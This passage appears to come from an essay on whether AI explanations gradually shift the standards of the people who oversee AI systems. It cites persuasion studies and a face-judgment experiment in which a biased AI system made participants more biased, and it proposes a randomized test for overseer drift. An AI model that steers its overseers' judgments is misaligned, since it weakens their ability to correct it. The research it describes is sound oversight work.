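A system can have a consistent outlook without being told to persuade anyone. Lyu and colleagues gave their chatbots moral principles to argue from, rather than a rating to change, and people still moved towards those principles. An overseer who reads one model's explanations all day may meet the same priorities in thousands of cases, which is far more exposure than the 20 minutes of persuasive conversation in the Hong Kong study. Nobody has measured whether the effects of such exposure accumulate or whether people stop responding as they get used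 to it.

Research on a simpler task comes closer to the routine of oversight. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials when the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. The 0.3% shows how often people reversed a judgment within seconds when the system didn't oppose it, and it is so low that disagreement must explain nearly all the changes. Working with the system also made participants' own judgments more biased, although nobody had told it to persuade them. People may change their judgments about faces more easily than their moral judgments.

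Warnings may reduce this kind of influence, even though they failed with the writing assistant. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that people who did a task with an AI system's help picked up less of its bias when they knew it could make errors. Overseers already know that the systems they review make mistakes, which may protect them somewhat.

A developer could use random assignment, as Lyu and colleagues did, to measure how routine work influences overseers. A randomly chosen half would record a verdict before reading the AI system's explanation of what it did, and the other half would read the explanation first, as many overseers do now. If the explanations shift overseers' standards, the two groups' verdicts on a fixed set of cases without explanations should gradually diverge. But both groups would eventually read the explanations, so the gap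 would probably understate the full effect.
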